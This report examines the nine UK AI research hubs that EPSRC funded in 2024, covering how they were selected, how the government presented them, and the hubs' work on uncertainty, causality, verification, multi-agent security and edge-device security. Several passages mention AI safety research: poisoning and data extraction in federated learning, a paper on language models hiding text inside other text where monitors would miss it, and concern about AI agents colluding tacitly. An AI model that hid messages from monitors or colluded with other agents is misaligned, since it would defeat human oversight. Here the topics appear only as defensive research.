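# Safety, trust and governance in the nine UK AI research hubs funded in 2024

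## How the nine hubs were chosen and how the government presented them

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is spending £80 million on nine university-led artificial intelligence (AI) research hubs in the United Kingdom. Each hub brings together academics from several universities and partners from industry and the public sector to work on one broad subject for five years from February 2024. EPSRC is the part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, that supports engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences.

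The government announced the hubs on 6 February 2024, the same day it published its response to a consultation on how existing regulators should deal with AI. Three months earlier, ministers had hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and had set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test such models. This raises the question of whether the hubs were part of this work on safety or ministers simply announced two things at once. Part of the answer lies in what EPSRC asked applicants for and in what officials and ministers wrote about the winners.

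### The hubs and six themes

UKRI, the funder, listed the nine hubs with their directors and subjects in its announcement, *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*.

| Hub | Lead university | Director | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbAI | Lancaster | Paul Fearnhead | Building probability and measures of uncertainty into AI methods |
| Erlangen | Oxford | Michael Bronstein | Geometry, topology and probability as a basis for AI |
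| INFORMED-AI | Bristol | Sidharth Jaggi | Information theory for systems of many interacting AI agents |
| CHAI | Edinburgh | Sotirios Tsaftaris | Cause and effect in healthcare data |
| National Edge AI | Newcastle | Rajiv Ranjan | Cyber threats and data quality in AI that runs near the source of its data |
| Generative Models | University College London | David Barber | Models that generate text, images and other data |
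| AI4CI | Bristol | Seth Bullock | Collective intelligence from real-time data, for example in pandemics and cities |
| APRIL | Edinburgh | Themis Prodromakis | AI tools for designing electronic materials and microchips |
| AIchemy | Liverpool and Imperial College London | Andrew Cooper and Kim Jelfs | AI and robotics for chemical discovery |

ProbAI, Erlangen and INFORMED-AI work on the mathematics behind AI. CHAI, National Edge AI, Generative Models and AI4CI received funding for work on "real data", meaning the messy data that hospitals, sensors and cities produce. APRIL and AIchemy use AI to do science and engineering.

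AI is trustworthy when users have good reason to rely on it because it is accurate, robust, explainable, secure and fair enough for the task. Most of the research that could help make AI trustworthy falls under six themes. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or tampered with. Uncertainty quantification measures how sure a model should be of each answer. Causality covers methods that estimate what an action would change, whereas ordinary machine learning finds only what tends to occur together. Explainability is how far people can find out why a system gave a particular output. Security means protecting AI systems and their data from interference such as cyber-attacks. Societal impact includes fairness, privacy and the other effects of AI on the people who use it or live with its decisions.

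A hub can take up any of these themes at one of three levels. A theme is a core question if the hub's researchers study it directly, as CHAI's researchers study causality. It is a stated aim if the hub declares it as a goal but does not research it. It is a general duty if the hub's only commitment to it is a condition of its grant. EPSRC set much the same conditions for all nine hubs, so a general duty does not distinguish them.

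### A plan from 2022

EPSRC planned the hubs well before the events of 2023, but in late 2022 it had not yet settled how many there would be. EPSRC's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2022), which officials completed on 27 September, describes a plan for up to four hubs on the foundations of AI. When EPSRC opened its two calls for bids on 22 November, it offered up to three hubs on foundations and up to six on real data and science. It set aside £20 million for the first call and £60 million for the second, which covered 80% of the full cost of the work. At a briefing for applicants on 2 December, EPSRC (2022) showed slides with the same total but a different number of hubs, committing to establish "up to eight hubs (£80 million)".

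Applicants had to submit short outlines by 9 February 2023. The government published its white paper on AI regulation in March. EPSRC accepted full bids from the shortlisted teams between 14 April and 8 June. *AI hubs for mathematical and computational foundations of AI* (EPSRC, 2023) records that EPSRC updated its published list of successful foundations outlines on 2 May so that others could join in before the deadline. The Bletchley summit followed in November. Both calls required projects to begin by 1 February 2024, five days before ministers announced them.

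So neither the white paper nor the summit could have shaped the calls. The white paper might have influenced the full bids, but only in minor ways, because EPSRC did not let teams change their vision or core leadership after the outline stage. However, the government had published an earlier paper on AI regulation in July 2022, four months before the calls opened, and at least one applicant team had read it closely.

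### What the two calls asked for

In the foundations call, UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence*, EPSRC asked for research on the "how" and "why" of modern AI systems and set no other priorities. "For illustrative purposes only", it listed uncertainty quantification, causality, vulnerabilities (interpretability, verifiability and robustness), algorithmic bias, algorithm development and the fundamentals of optimisation. Four of the six bear directly on whether people can trust an AI system. But applicants were free to ignore all of them, and the slides from December 2022 describe them "As examples (but not steers!)". The same list appears word for word in C2D3's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence*, a Cambridge data-science centre's copy of the call from the outline stage, so officials did not add trust to the brief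 after the white paper.

In the larger call, UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research*, EPSRC instead wanted AI specialists to work with "problem-holders", people with a practical problem to solve, to "advance AI and accelerate AI adoption". A typical hub was to have a full-time business engagement manager, a post the foundations call does not mention. Applicants on the real-data side had to choose from four areas of focus: uncertainty quantification, real-time and dynamic data, complex data, and hybrid AI. EPSRC hoped to fund most or all of these areas, which gave uncertainty quantification, one of the six themes, a firmer place than it had in the foundations call. On the science side, the call suggested work in chemistry, engineering, materials and physics, and did not treat the reliability of AI as a separate topic.

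The two calls had the same text on responsible innovation, EPSRC's term for considering the ethical and social effects of research while doing it. Hubs had to "embed principles of responsible innovation" throughout their activities, along with those of "trusted research", which here concerns national security. They also had to consider bias, privacy, security and ethics "where appropriate". Reviewers were to judge these plans under research quality, one of the primary criteria, and EPSRC warned that it would not fund a project that had overlooked ethical concerns.

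The responsible innovation duty is more than a formality, but other duties were backed by stronger requirements. One of the nine additional grant conditions in the foundations call lets the funder suspend payments if a hub fails to embed trusted research. None of those conditions lets it do so over responsible innovation. Both calls also required every hub to fund at least one post responsible for equality, diversity and inclusion, and neither required a post for responsible innovation. A hub could meet its responsible innovation duty with a serious programme of work on the social effects of AI or with much less.

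EPSRC had another reason not to ask for more. It was running a separate competition on responsible AI at the same time, with three other funders. According to a notice that the University of Cambridge (2022) posted on 1 December, the competition had a budget of £31.2 million and would award up to £25 million to a single team to drive the national agenda on "responsible and trustworthy" AI. EPSRC (2022) told an applicant in its written answers that the award was "specifically not a hub" and was meant to convene the research community. The result was Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a national programme led from the University of Southampton. UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* gives the consortium's funding as £31 million.

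EPSRC still expected every hub to behave responsibly. On another of its December slides, it told applicants that all hubs would need "a focus on responsible and trustworthy AI development". But it funded a different body to work mainly on responsible AI.

### Thirty-one bids for nine awards

Thirty-one teams reached the full-bid stage. EPSRC funded 3 of the 8 in foundations, 4 of the 11 in real data and 2 of the 12 in science and engineering. It published a summary of every shortlisted outline, so readers can see what it turned down as well as what it chose.

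MOSAIC (Mathematics of Stable and Trustworthy AI Computation) was the unfunded bid closest to the government's regulatory agenda. Its summary is in UKRI's *Mathematical and Computational Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, the foundations shortlist. Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge led a team of nine, who started from well-known failures of AI systems. An imperceptible change to a photograph can make a system mistake a chair for a toaster, and a system that reconstructs medical scans can insert features from earlier, unrelated scans. The team thought that research on such weaknesses had become an arms race between attackers and defenders "with no end in sight". They proposed to work out mathematically when a class of AI tools must be vulnerable to attack, so that developers would know where a defence was possible. To show the national need, they cited three principles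 from the government's July 2022 paper: that AI should be safe, that it should be technically secure and work as designed, and that it should be suitably transparent and explainable. They expected their results to inform regulation.

Decentralized AI, another unfunded foundations bid, came from a team led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. The team argued that over the coming decades AI systems would interact with each other as well as with people, and that this would worsen the faults of current systems. Their questions included how to prevent such systems from tacitly colluding, and whether and how a guarantee of robustness for one component carries over to a chain of several. They planned work on private training data, learning, game theory and formal verification, which uses logic to prove that a system will behave as specified.

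The record does not show that EPSRC passed over safety research when it had the chance to fund it. EPSRC published no reasons for its decisions, and a bid could fail at more than one stage. Bids were rejected if most of their written reviews were unfavourable. The rest went to interview, where panels were to weigh the balance of the whole portfolio as well as the merit of each proposal. EPSRC had told applicants that the hardest cases would be closely ranked bids on very similar questions. The winning teams were also concerned with safety and related problems. Fearnhead's team complained in their outline of "overly confident predictions" and uninterpretable decisions, Bronstein's promised safer models, and Jaggi's wanted systems of many agents to withstand unwanted collective effects, a subject close to Wooldridge's. All eight foundations outlines include something on robustness, safety or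 explanation. This is partly to be expected, because EPSRC had put such topics in its list of examples, but it does mean that EPSRC was not avoiding the topic when it turned down MOSAIC.

The other two shortlists are more mixed. In UKRI's *Artificial Intelligence Hubs for Real Data*, CHAI's team presented causal methods as the key to "robust, responsible and trustworthy AI". The Met Office and six universities proposed improving weather and climate models in the only shortlisted bid with uncertainty quantification in its title. It did not win, and none of the four winning outlines uses the term. Uncertainty quantification, which EPSRC had singled out for real data, ended up mainly with ProbAI, a foundations hub. In UKRI's *Artificial Intelligence hubs for Scientific and Engineering Research*, a chemistry team from Bristol put the word "trustworthy" in the title of its bid and proposed controls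 to prevent abuse of AI tools that design molecules. EPSRC chose AIchemy, whose outline has no comparable passage. Again, the reason is unknown, and a one-page summary is weak evidence of what a full proposal contained.

Researchers on losing bids could still join the hubs. EPSRC expected people to sit on more than one team, and in the call for real data and science it allowed hubs to add investigators from unsuccessful bids during the hubs' lifetime. Some were on a winning team from the beginning. Hana Chockler of King's College London was a member of both MOSAIC and CHAI. Wooldridge and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who led an unfunded bid on reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error), were on the Generative Models team. Ruth Misener, also of Imperial, led another of the losing foundations bids and was on the AIchemy team. The hubs therefore gained some of these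 researchers' expertise, but not the programmes they had designed.

### 6 February 2024

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a command paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the government's reply to the consultation. Two neighbouring paragraphs in it show where officials thought the hubs belonged.

Paragraph 19 is about help for regulators, and item 19(v) is about research. DSIT wanted public investment in AI research to support "the government's safety agenda", and it reported that UKRI had made a new promise to improve the links between regulators and UKRI-funded researchers. DSIT gave four examples of investments that could serve this purpose, none of which was one of the nine new hubs: RAi UK, the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems hub (an older UKRI programme), UKRI's centres for doctoral training in AI, and the Alan Turing Institute,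 the national institute for data science and AI.

The hubs appear in paragraph 20, which opens, "AI regulation will only work within a wider ecosystem that champions the industry." DSIT listed the £80 million for the hubs alongside other investments, including £1.5 billion for public supercomputers and Microsoft's £2.5 billion for data centres. The hubs' task was to help AI "tackle complex problems across applications from healthcare treatments to power-efficient electronics". The executive summary similarly presents them as part of "wider support for the AI ecosystem".

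DSIT's list of four examples is limited evidence, because DSIT introduced it with the words "such as". In the executive summary, DSIT also described UKRI's promise as covering future investments in AI research, which could well include the hubs. The hubs were only days old and had nothing yet to offer a regulator. Even so, DSIT announced the nine hubs in the paragraph on industry rather than the one on research for safety.

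The UK government blurred this distinction in its press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, by promising "nearly £90 million" for the nine hubs and "a partnership with the US on responsible AI" in a single sentence. These were separate schemes, with £80 million for the hubs and £9 million for the partnership. The government gave the £9 million figure on its own only much further down, after a passage on AISI. A quick reader could take "responsible AI" to describe the hubs too, and conclude that the government was putting nearly £90 million into responsible AI when the scheme with that label had about a tenth of the money. The next sentence should have corrected this impression, since it described the hubs as supporting British expertise in "harnessing the technology" in healthcare, chemistry and mathematics. DSIT avoided the problem in the command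 paper by listing the £9 million separately, and so did UKRI in its announcement.

UKRI's leaders did connect the hubs with ethics, however. Ottoline Leyser, its chief executive, said that the hubs underlined the country's commitment to leadership in "AI research, innovation and ethical deployment". Charlotte Deane, executive chair of EPSRC, said of her council's work in general that it supports research to ensure that AI "is developed and used in an ethical and responsible way", but when she discussed the hubs themselves she spoke of revolutionary tools, productivity and economic growth. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, credited the hubs with "cutting-edge breakthroughs" and used the phrase "responsible AI" only for a set of small arts and humanities projects that UKRI announced alongside them. He also said the investment was "only possible as a result of our pro-innovation approach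 to AI". The dates give that claim little support, because EPSRC had earmarked the same £80 million by 2022.

The universities repeated the official language and sometimes strengthened it. The University of Bristol's *Bristol scientists supercharge Artificial Intelligence in revolutionary £80 million national initiative* turned Leyser's remark about commitment into a statement that the hubs "seek to ensure" that the UK keeps a leading role in research, innovation and ethical deployment. The Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs* stays closer to paragraph 20, describing the nine hubs' common aim as AI that can "evolve and tackle complex problems". Phrases like these passed from one press office to another and are weak evidence of what anybody planned to study. The short descriptions of the individual hubs at the end of UKRI's announcement are more useful, because although they also contain words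 such as "uncertainty", "resilient" and "secure", they use them to refer to the research.

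## Uncertainty, causes and mathematical guarantees: four hubs that study reliability

ProbAI, CHAI, Erlangen and INFORMED-AI each study a different way in which AI can become unreliable. ProbAI studies how models can give answers with much more confidence than the evidence justifies. CHAI studies how they can treat a correlation as a cause, and Erlangen studies how they can fail in conditions their developers did not foresee. INFORMED-AI studies how several systems that each work well alone can cause trouble together. Some part of reliability is a core question for all four hubs, not only an aim or a grant condition. The hubs are nearly three years into their five-year grants, and it is easier to establish what they set out to do than which results the grants paid for.

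### ProbAI and overconfident predictions

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that determine its output. Developers train the network by searching for one setting of these numbers that fits the training data well, but many other settings would usually fit about as well. The different settings tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and can disagree widely on other inputs, but the user sees only the answer from the chosen setting.

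Suppose three versions of a model for reading scans fit the data equally well. For a typical patient, their estimates of the probability of a tumour are 97%, 95% and 96%. For a patient with unusual anatomy, the estimates are 99%, 60% and 15%. A hospital using only the first version would see "99%" for the second patient, even though the data show very little about that patient. The average of the three estimates, 58%, reflects this uncertainty much better.

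Probabilistic AI does this averaging over all plausible settings:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Here x is the new input, y is a possible answer, D is the training data and θ is one setting of the parameters. The first term inside the integral is the prediction from that setting. The second, called the posterior, is how plausible the setting is given the data, and it determines how much weight that setting's prediction gets.

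The average can still be wrong when the models share a weakness. For example, if every plausible version learned from a single make of scanner, they may all agree on a wrong answer for images from another make. One check is calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should turn out to be right, as Richard Lane of the defence technology company QinetiQ explained in a talk whose abstract appears in the Erlangen AI Hub's *Mathematical Foundations of AI conference brings leading researchers to Oxford* (2026). Calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that gave every patient the average risk for the population would be well calibrated but of no use to a doctor.

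The posterior makes the calculation hard. By Bayes' rule, p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D), and working out p(D) means adding up p(D|θ) p(θ) over every possible setting of the parameters. If each parameter could take only ten values, a network with ten parameters would have ten billion settings. For a network with a billion parameters, the number of settings would be about a billion digits long.

Researchers therefore use approximate methods. Sampling methods move among the settings and visit each region in proportion to its plausibility. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, which is faster but often understates the uncertainty. *Unveiling the Power of Uncertainty* (2025), a paper from outside the hub about estimating the ages of stars, used sampling despite the longer computing time because variational inference would have given samples only from an approximation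 of the posterior.

ProbAI's founders wrote in their outline bid, which UKRI published, that AI developers often take "shortcuts in modelling and inference" to handle large and complex data. The hub wants to develop methods that can handle such data without these shortcuts. One intended use is in emulators, which are neural networks that imitate slow computer simulations, such as weather models. ProbAI argues that most emulators need to include uncertainty estimates so that users know when to trust them. The hub also plans to study how AI models behave in mathematical limits, which could help researchers understand why the models work and choose between designs.

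The ProbAI Hub's *Winter Newsletter* (2025) describes research by Teresa Klatzer of the University of Edinburgh on fluorescence microscopy, where too much light damages living cells, so researchers have to reconstruct images from very little of it. She plans to combine what a generative model has learned about how such images look with the physics of the microscope, so that the result shows how confident a biologist can be in each part of the picture. Rocco Caprio of the University of Warwick is studying how quickly certain algorithms settle on an answer and how stable they are when disturbed. The hub had also funded eight smaller projects, at least four of which were workshops or summer schools. One workshop was on "post-Bayesian" methods, which modify the standard averaging rule, partly for situations in which none of the models is right.

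These are plans, not findings. Searches found no papers that acknowledge ProbAI's grant, but such searches can miss papers, and the grant may well have supported some.

### CHAI and the difference between seeing and doing

CHAI works on predicting what would happen to patients if doctors treated them differently. Better measures of uncertainty would not solve this problem, because a model can make accurate, well-calibrated predictions of what happens to patients and still give bad advice about treatment.

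Statisticians write the first as P(Y|X), the probability of outcome Y among people who happened to receive treatment X. The second is P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y if doctors gave X to everyone regardless of their condition. Consider an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, where doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest:

| Patients | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
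| Severe cases | 280 of 400 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 95 of 100 (95%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| All | 375 of 500 (75%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |

The drug helps both severe and mild cases. But overall, 75% of patients survive with it and 82% without it, because four-fifths of the patients who got it were severely ill. A model trained only on treatment and survival data would reproduce these overall rates, so using it to choose treatments would steer doctors away from the drug.

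The correction is to work out the survival rate for each level of severity and then weight the rates by how common each level is among all patients:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X,z) P(z)

where z is severity. Half of the 1,000 patients are severe cases, so survival would be 82.5% if everyone received the drug and 70% if nobody did. The drug saves about one patient in eight, and the simpler model would have withheld it.

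This calculation assumes that severity is the only thing that affects both the doctors' choice and the patients' survival. If doctors also avoided giving the drug to frail patients, and nobody recorded frailty, some or all of the apparent benefit could come from the treated patients being stronger to begin with. The table would look the same, and adding more patients to it would not help. Only outside knowledge, or a trial that assigns the drug at random, can rule this out. CHAI's researchers are working on combining evidence from trials and observations, and a CHAI poster (2025) describes methods for using both to suggest treatments.

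Another response is to calculate a range that must contain the true effect, rather than a single answer. Researchers can sometimes do this if they can say how badly an assumption might fail. CHAI's list of publications, *Delivering World-Class Science*, includes two 2024 papers on bounds of this type, both co-written by Ricardo Silva of University College London. A range is less satisfying to a doctor than a single number, but it more accurately reflects what the data can support.

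Causal methods are also relevant to bias. Oberije and colleagues' 2025 study, from the same list, assessed AI on 306,839 mammograms and reported results separately by region, age, breast density and ethnicity. Separate results can show that a system is less accurate for one group, but not why. The disease might look different in that group, it might be rarer in the training data, or doctors might have missed more cases when they labelled the images. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and choosing the right one requires a view about what produced the data.

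The same reasoning applies when a model moves from one hospital to another. If the new hospital has older patients, the model may need new weights for each age group. If the model had learned to recognise a scanner instead of a disease, it needs retraining. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) is about such changes and acknowledges CHAI's grant. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) also acknowledges the grant, and concerns the more ambitious task of working out from data what causes what. These two papers are better evidence of what the hub has supported than the publication list, which includes a paper from 2023, before the hub began.

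CHAI's work on explanation needs fewer untestable assumptions than its work on treatment. Researchers cannot observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time, but they can repeatedly cover parts of an image, rerun the model and see whether its answer changes. Several papers on CHAI's list explain image classifiers without access to their inner workings, including one by David Kelly, Hana Chockler and Nathan Blake on why a model reports that a scan shows no tumour. Counterfactual images, which show how a patient's scan might have looked without the disease, are harder to check because there is no real version to compare them with. Both kinds of explanation are about the model rather than the illness, so they can show that a classifier relies on the wrong part of a scan but not what is wrong with the patient.

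### Erlangen: symmetry and proof

The Erlangen hub is named after the programme that the mathematician Felix Klein published in 1872, which treated geometry as the study of what stays the same when shapes are moved or transformed. The hub's researchers want to give AI a similar mathematical foundation, and symmetry is the clearest example of how that could make a model more reliable.

Suppose that a model f predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule x. If a chemist rotates the molecule, the forces should rotate with it. For a rotation g, this requirement is

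f(g·x) = g·f(x)

and mathematicians call a model that satisfies it equivariant. Developers can show a model many rotated examples and hope that it learns the rule, or they can build the rule in. For images and quarter-turns, one way is to run any model on all four orientations, turn each answer back and average the four. The combined model then obeys the equation exactly, even for images unlike any in its training data.

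The equation guarantees only consistency, so a model that is wrong about a molecule in one position will be equally wrong about it in every other. Building in a symmetry that the problem does not have is harmful. For example, a model that gave the same label to a digit and to that digit rotated by 180 degrees could not tell a 6 from a 9.

Researchers disagree about how much symmetry to build into models. At the hub's September 2026 conference, Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam argued that equivariance now adds no overhead and that larger models are no substitute for it. But the Erlangen AI Hub's *Publications* lists a 2025 paper, co-authored by the hub's director, Michael Bronstein, on predicting the forces between atoms "without Explicit Equivariance". A model that only learns a symmetry from examples may come close to obeying the equation, but it has no mathematical guarantee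 of obeying it exactly.

One of the four questions in Erlangen's outline bid was whether geometry and topology, the study of shape, could help to show "when and how" machine-learning models "work and fail". That makes robustness a core question for the hub. Its work on formal verification comes closest to answering this directly. The publication list includes papers on verifying the policies, or decision rules, of automated systems, on neural control barrier functions and on policies that remain reliable in uncertain environments.

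Many verification proofs rely on a certificate, a function that assigns a danger score of zero or more to every state a system can be in. If the score is at most 1 where the system starts, is at least 100 in every unsafe state, and on average never rises from one step to the next, then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 100. With a neural certificate, researchers train a network to produce the scores, and a separate program checks that the conditions hold across whole regions of states. This check gives a much stronger guarantee than testing, which covers only the cases that somebody tried. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, which a robot with worn brakes may no longer match.

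Erlangen groups some of its papers under its four questions, but as of March 2026 its list recorded no papers under "Understanding learning" or "Understanding decision-making". This probably understates the work on decisions, since the papers on robust policies appear further down the list without a theme. The list is also a poor guide to what the grant paid for, because it includes papers first posted in 2022 and does not identify which ones the hub funded.

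### INFORMED-AI: many agents at once

Suppose 1,000 self-driving cars must choose between two roads, each with room for 600 cars an hour. A live traffic report shows that the eastern road is clear, so every car takes it, causing a jam. Each car's choice was sensible, but they would almost certainly have avoided the jam if each had picked a road by coin toss.

INFORMED-AI's team used traffic as an example in its outline bid. It also described smart homes that destabilise the power grid by all switching on their appliances when the wind picks up, and trading programs that destabilise a market by reacting to the same news. These problems can occur without any individual agent malfunctioning, so testing each agent separately would not reveal them.

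Differences between the agents and the way they communicate may be part of the remedy. INFORMED-AI's *Research* points out that a mixture of behaviours can make a group more robust, and that connecting every agent to all the others is not always best. The hub also plans algorithms in which agents monitor their neighbours and agree on which ones an attacker has compromised.

INFORMED-AI's main tool is information theory, the mathematics of sending and processing information. The hub's *What We Do* describes its purpose as finding fundamental limits and guiding the design of algorithms that approach them.

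In the first, a health service wants to know what share of patients have a condition, and the patients want privacy. Each patient's device reports the truth with probability three-quarters and the opposite otherwise. Seeing a report can then change someone's odds that the patient has the condition by at most a factor of three. The service can still correct for the false reports and estimate the share, but if the true share is near one-half, it needs about four times as many patients to be as accurate as it would be with truthful reports. Information theory can establish the minimum extra data that any method would need to protect privacy.

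The second case concerns false reports. If five sensors report whether a valve is open and two of them are faulty, a majority vote still gives the right answer. If three could be faulty, no method that uses only the reports can guarantee the right answer, because when three sensors report "open" and two report "closed", either group could be the faulty one.

INFORMED-AI's *Work Packages* sets out harder versions of these problems. In one package, led by Ayalvadi Ganesh, Sidharth Jaggi and Po-Ling Loh, many agents try to learn about a changing world while limiting what they send and reveal, and some may be hostile. The researchers want bounds that fit the specific problem, since a worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic for ordinary cases. Another package extends error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message, to protect learning systems against manipulated data.

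Security and privacy are therefore core questions for this hub, but, as with ProbAI, searches found no paper that acknowledges its grant. The hub's researchers are publishing, however. According to a post by Lee on the hub's website, the ACM SIGMETRICS conference accepted a paper by Sanidhay Bhambay, Thirupathaiah Vasantam and Neil Walton for June 2025.

### Does the theory carry over to large models?

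There is a good case that this work, if it all succeeded, would make AI safer. People need to know when to doubt an answer, whether it comes from a small program that reads X-rays or a general-purpose chatbot. Peter Grindrod, an Oxford mathematician who took part in Erlangen's conference, described the aim as replacing "blind trust with warranted confidence". Much of the AI that hospitals and factories use is small and specialised, so a result that held only for such systems would still protect people.

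The objection to mathematical guarantees is that the most capable models are very different from the ones mathematicians can analyse. The hubs' own work partly supports this. Averaging over plausible models becomes harder as the number of parameters grows. Verification also becomes harder in larger networks, because programs that track the range of possible outputs tend to give looser estimates with each layer. Verification also needs an exact definition of failure, which engineers can write for a collision between two drones but nobody has for harmful advice.

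INFORMED-AI's outline bid was about systems of "relatively simple agents", and one of its work packages assumes that the agents' observations are independent. That assumption may not hold for many of today's agents, which run on copies of the same few large models and may make the same mistakes. If the errors of 1,000 agents had a correlation of one-half, their average would be about as informative as that of two independent agents, and a guarantee that treated all 1,000 as independent would be badly wrong.

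The Erlangen AI Hub described a "considerable gap" between what modern systems can do and what theorists understand about when they fail. At the same conference, Coralia Cartis of Oxford presented a method for recovering training data from a trained network, which matters for privacy. It works if the network is wide enough and the attacker has its gradients and its parameters from both before and after training. Few outsiders would have all of that for a commercial model, so the result shows that a leak is possible but not that it is likely in practice.

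A proof that one algorithm works may not apply once developers switch to another, but a proof that no algorithm can do a task also covers large neural networks, as long as the task is the same. For example, no language model, however capable, could identify the three faulty sensors from their reports alone. INFORMED-AI's more abstract work could therefore be useful for large models even if the hub never studies one.

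The hubs also seem to be moving towards studying large models directly. ProbAI planned a workshop for June 2026 on the theory of scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, and listed "Bayesian LLMs" among the topics of another that September. CHAI lists a 2024 paper on fine-tuning language models to learn causal features that hold up in new conditions. Erlangen lists work on the attention layers in language models and a paper by Antonio Norelli and Bronstein, "LLMs Can Hide Text in Other Text of the Same Length", whose subject matters to anyone who monitors what AI systems write.

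The project most relevant to safety may be one that Erlangen carried out with Microsoft Research. The University of Oxford describes it as using topology to study the shape of a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, "under adversarial influences". Each input produces a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers can use topology to describe the clusters and holes that these points form. If manipulated inputs reliably produced a different shape from ordinary ones, developers could use the difference as a warning sign without having to prove anything about the whole model. Its value would depend on whether it also appeared in attacks that the researchers had not studied.

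## Security, generative models and social effects: the five other hubs

Erlangen's project with Microsoft Research is about people who manipulate the inputs to a language model. Security is a core question for National Edge AI, led from Newcastle University. It studies similar interference with AI in vehicles, medical devices and street sensors, which are often easier to reach than a data centre. Generative Models and AI4CI also research parts of safety and societal impact, but many of their projects have other purposes. APRIL concentrates on using AI for electronics, and AIchemy on using it for chemistry.

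### National Edge AI and the spread of bad data

Edge AI can respond faster than a system that sends everything to the cloud, and it lets private data stay where it was collected. But edge devices have little computing power, often lose their connection and aren't protected by a data centre's security. The hub's outline bid, which UKRI published, divides an edge system into three tiers. Tier 1 is the sensors, Tier 2 is the edge devices that control them, such as the computer in a car, and Tier 3 is cloud storage and processing.

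The hub wants to protect all three tiers from what it calls cyber disturbances. Newcastle University's *Driving transformative innovations with AI research* (2024) uses the term for faults in systems and software, human error, environmental noise and cyber-attacks, although the hub planned to concentrate on attacks. It makes sense to study them together because false readings harm a model that learns from them, whether a fault or a saboteur produced them. The defences differ, however, because an attacker, unlike a broken sensor, can change tactics to avoid detection.

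Suppose that electric car batteries start to fail at 60°C, and that a faulty batch of sensors (Tier 1) reads ten degrees too high. The computers in the affected cars (Tier 2) will learn that failures start at 70°C. Warnings in those cars will still come on time, because the same faulty sensors trigger them. But if the cloud (Tier 3) combines what all the cars have learned and sends the result back, cars with accurate sensors could get their warnings too late.

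Federated learning is the usual way to combine what many devices have learned, and Ranjan (2025), in *UK's National Edge AI Hub*, presented it as relevant to all the hub's workstreams. A central server sends a model to each device. The devices train it on their own data and return only their changes to the model. The server merges these changes and sends out the updated model. Keeping the data on the devices helps privacy, but it prevents the server from inspecting the data for errors.

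One bad update can do a lot of damage to the shared model. If nine devices send updates that raise a number in the model by 1 and a tenth device sends one that lowers it by 91, the average update lowers it by 8.2. The server could use the median instead, which raises it by 1. However, a hospital that treats a rare disease may also send unusual updates, and a server that ignores outliers would learn nothing from that hospital's patients. Federated learning does not guarantee privacy either, because an attacker can sometimes work out private data from the updates. Ranjan listed attacks that corrupt the shared model and others that extract information from it.

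The hub's researchers plan to describe how disturbances affect a system, fit complex models onto small devices, and repair damaged data and models. Repair may be the hardest part, since deleting a false reading does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Ranjan wrote that a method for running complex models on small devices to detect unknown disturbances and heal the damage "does not exist". Four months later, *Safeguarding AI at the National Edge AI Hub* (Ojha, 2025) still listed monitoring and recovering data and models as challenges.

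The outline bid named two test cases, autonomous electric vehicles and remote healthcare. The hub can use realistic data from Newcastle's Urban Observatory, a network of city sensors that held over 12 billion observations in 2024 and was adding more than 400 a second. The healthcare case involves more than security. If a heart monitor in a patient's home stops sending readings, the network may have failed or the patient may have taken it off, and a doctor needs to know which. In slides about care at home, the National Edge AI Hub (2025) assigned attacks and accuracy to computer scientists, reliability and explanation to medical researchers, and privacy, law and ethics to social scientists.

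By 2026 the hub was also working on battery monitoring for drivers and fleet operators, according to *Inside the National Edge AI Hub*, an account by the consultancy STL Partners of a conversation with Ranjan that February. He said the hub tests AI systems for extreme failures and looks for warning signs that operators should monitor. Newcastle University's *How is Edge AI increasing cyber resilience for everyone?* describes continuous monitoring tools and work with hospitals on diagnosis that protects privacy. Neither account gives figures for how many faults or attacks the hub's tools catch.

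Lancaster University's *Edge AI hub receives £500k funding for research into cyber threats* reports a £500,000 share for research on risks to AI at the edge. STL Partners puts EPSRC's investment in the whole hub at £12 million, while the University of Hull records a grant of £9.6 million. These two figures are probably consistent, because EPSRC pays 80% of the full cost and 80% of £12 million is £9.6 million.

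### How much of Generative Models' work is about trust?

The Generative Models hub, known publicly as the Gen AI Hub, says its purpose is to make generative AI "more customisable, reliable and trustworthy". Its *FAQs* page gives a narrower overall goal, which is to create tools that industry, science and government can use to fine-tune models, or train them further for particular jobs. Further down, the page lists privacy, fairness and legal responsibility for faulty outputs among the challenges the hub could address. Customisation can also conflict with trust, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards that the original developer trained into a model.

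The hub has published more direct evidence on reliability than there is in National Edge AI's public accounts. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which acknowledges the hub's grant, tested 11 models that answer questions about images. It altered the images in 133 ways, for example by adding fog, noise or blur at different strengths, and measured how far the models' accuracy fell.

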